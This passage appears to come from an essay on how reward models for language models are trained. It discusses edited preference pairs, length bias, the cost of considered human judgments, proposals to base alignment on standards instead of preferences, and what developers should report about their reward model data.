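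Making such pairs from edited copies takes little computation. Li and colleagues built about 22,000 caption pairs in ten seconds on a single processor core. With equal numbers of pairs, their scoring layers improved by 3 to 5 points more when trained on edited captions than on a curated preference dataset. Even careful editing did not control for length, however. On one benchmark's questions about safety and bias, the scoring layer for a 2-billion-parameter base model got 99.8% right, while the one for an 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%. Li and colleagues attribute both results to length.

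Pairs written by a language model carry a different risk. If the model writes both responses in one go, it may write them as a deliberate contrast, and a reward model can learn the stylistic cues instead of the content. Even responses written separately may share their writer's habits. For this reason, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of how reward models become misaligned that uses pairs on subjects such as medical, financial and relationship advice, tested its reward models on 799 pairs written by a different language model.

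A deeper limitation is that pairs that vary one quality at a time don't cover trade-offs, which are a large part of considered values. Suppose 90% of original pages have the facts right and 70% have a suitably kind tone. Edits to the facts then produce an ideal score gap of log 9, or about 2.2, and edits to the tone produce one of about 0.85. If the reward model simply adds these gaps, it gives an accurate but harsh answer a 79% chance of beating a kind but wrong one. This ranking may be sensible, but it reflects how often writers get each quality right, not how much anyone thinks accuracy matters compared with kindness. The model can learn that only if somebody judges pairs where the two conflict.

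### Web text for competence and people for values

Fan and colleagues describe their method "not as a replacement for human feedback" but as a foundation that could make feedback cheaper and extend its reach. This is sensible, because web text can teach a reward model which responses fit a prompt, and human ratings can teach it which of those responses people want. In their experiment, preference data helped more after web training than without it. However, the reward model gained little outside mathematics and safety, possibly because it forgot some of what it had learned when the training text changed.

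Only half of the preference data in that experiment came from people hired to make comparisons. Fan and colleagues drew equally on four datasets, two of which contain such comparisons. Of the other two, UltraFeedback contains a language model's judgments, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses votes on Reddit.

Hired raters see both responses, which web authors don't. But they often work fast, and they usually judge on behalf of someone else, such as a person asking about their own debt. The HelpSteer3 raters, who could look up facts and had to explain each choice, came somewhat closer to considered judgment.

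Some researchers have tried to elicit values more slowly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they thought deserved attention in that situation. Participants then judged whether one value was wiser than another for the same situation. About 89% felt well represented by the process. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named these people as experts in advance.

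This is encouraging evidence that ordinary people will do more than pick the answer they like. It doesn't show that the resulting advice would serve users better, because participants rated the process rather than the advice. The interviewer was also a language model, which may have suggested some of the values it recorded.

Discussion can change people's judgments too. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had a language model draft statements for small groups debating British political questions, then revise them after criticism. Participants often moved towards a shared position, so a rating collected before the discussion would often have recorded a different opinion. Their agreement doesn't prove that their judgment improved, since people also converge under social pressure.

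The main obstacle is cost. Christian and colleagues' experiments suggest that it takes around 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference in values between two base models. If each considered comparison took half an hour and cost $15, 100,000 would cost $1.5 million, about three times the typical data contract that Lambert describes. A large developer could afford this, while a smaller one could collect a thousand considered comparisons for $15,000 and use them to choose between reward models trained on cheaper data. The smaller developer would also learn how often quick and considered judgments differ, which would show whether considered judgments are worth buying.

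### Replacing preferences with standards

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, interests and values. He finds revealed preferences inadequate, since people sometimes choose what harms them, want to harm others, or have learned to want little because they never had much. Gabriel argues that AI should instead follow fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection.

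In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that all stakeholders would negotiate. They accept learning a reward from preferences for narrow tasks where people are willing to compare everything on one scale. For a general assistant, they think the target should be the ideal of a good assistant.

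For the student who wants the height of the room, a standard for mathematics tutors might require an explanation that the student can follow, at least until the student has shown that they know the method. Raters would then judge whether a response meets that standard, regardless of the student's wish on Thursday night to copy the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that preference datasets can already contain critiques and judgments about individual rules, so developers could collect such data without changing much.

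Edelman and colleagues propose a more structured alternative, "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to their other values. In a record of choices, someone who puts work before family out of ambition looks the same as someone who does it under social pressure. A thick model is meant to distinguish the two. They also criticise values written as plain text, including an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, because text alone doesn't settle what a value is or how to apply it in a new case. They acknowledge that their alternative is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

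A good objection to these proposals is that they may override people's own preferences. John Harsanyi favoured informed preferences over actual ones, but he still held in 1977 that a person's own wants must be the final test of what is good for that person. Without this test, an expert who dislikes how people live can always claim to know their real interests. The tutoring standard can easily become paternalistic in this way. A parent checking homework may already know the method and only want the answer, and a student with four assignments due may have reasonably decided that geometry matters least.

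Preference data are also easier to check than standards. A developer can test whether a reward model predicts choices it hasn't seen, but two people can disagree about whether an answer meets the same standard. Negotiation still leaves somebody with the power to decide who takes part. Edelman and colleagues say their approach imposes no single vision of a good life, but it limits what counts as a value, and a person whose deepest concern falls outside those limits could fairly complain.

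These objections are stronger against standards that override what people ask for than against standards that fill gaps, such as what a tutor should do when a student hasn't said whether they want an explanation. OpenAI takes a similar line in its revised Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of it, within firm limits and subject to human oversight. So a student who asks only for the answer would normally get "16 feet", unless something else in the conversation suggested they would value an explanation.

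An instruction is usually better evidence of considered values than a click, because the person put it into words and can correct it, though it can still express an impulse. Instructions are also a practical target for a pretrained reward model, because they appear in the prompt, and judging whether a response fits its prompt is the skill continuation training teaches best. However, web pages seldom contain instructions addressed to an assistant, so the skill may carry over only partly.

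### What a developer should report

Whichever approach a developer takes, outsiders need to know what the score is based on. Li and colleagues recommend that every paper on a reward model state which pairs it learned from. Maini and colleagues propose a "data safety report card" for each training corpus, which would show the spread of safety grades in a sample and how often certain kinds of harmful content appear per million tokens. A similar card could show grades for commercial bias. A useful report on a pretrained reward model would cover at least the following.

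| Source of the score | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Text | Websites, dates, subjects, and estimated shares of commercial and machine-written pages |
| Filters | The grading instructions, who wrote them, which model applied them, how much text they removed, and a sample of it |
| Comparisons | Where the rejected texts came from, how often both texts came from the same page, and how they differed in length and style |
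| Base model | Its name, any earlier training on instructions or ratings, and its results with several untrained scoring layers |
| Human judgments | Who gave them, what they were told, how long they took, and any labelled benchmark used to choose settings |

Current descriptions of data filtering often list only the kinds of text removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes filters for duplicates, sexual content and unnecessary personal data. Such a list doesn't show how much text each filter removed or what it removed by mistake.

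Many developers build on a base model from another company and can't describe its training text, but they can still name the model and publish audits of what it favours, such as Christian and colleagues' ranking of one-word answers. If developers fully disclosed their filters, web publishers could use the details to write sales pages that pass. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the grading instructions and a sample of rejected pages while giving only outside auditors access to the classifier.
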